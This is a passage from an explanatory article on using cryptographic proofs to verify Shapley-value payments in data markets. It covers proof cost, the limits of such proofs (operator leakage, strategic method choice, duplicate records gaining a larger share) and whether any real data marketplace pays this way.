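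Creating the proof took between 6 and 135 seconds for ten datasets of up to 10,000 records, and 24 and 38 minutes for two collections of 50,000 to 60,000 images. Checking it always took less than five seconds. But the proofs are large, at over a gigabyte for each image collection.

A valid proof shows that the operator applied the agreed formula to the committed data. It doesn't show that the formula suits the buyer's model or that the buyer's test cases are representative. The operator still sees everyone's data and could leak it. If the participants let the operator choose the method after seeing the data, the operator could pick a favourable one and still prove that the calculation was correct.

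The proof also does not stop copying. If all $m$ records in a bucket have the correct label, each receives $1/m$, so a seller who commits a copy under another account gets a larger total share, and the proof is still valid.

### Use in practice

Si and Pei list AWS Data Exchange, Windows Azure Marketplace, Dawex and Datarade among the active data markets, but don't cite them as examples of paying by the Shapley value. Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that Azure's marketplace supported charging for each record returned, and that some vendors on Datarade also charged per record. These prices determine what a buyer pays a vendor, and a vendor who owns all the data doesn't have to divide the payment. ProRata has to divide half its revenue among publishers, but it can do that without calculating Shapley values.

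It is unclear whether any operating data market or AI licensing scheme pays by the Shapley value, or how such a scheme would treat duplicates. Charging per record doesn't avoid the problem, because duplicates still earn money unless the market merges them. That money comes from the buyer rather than from the other sellers' shares.
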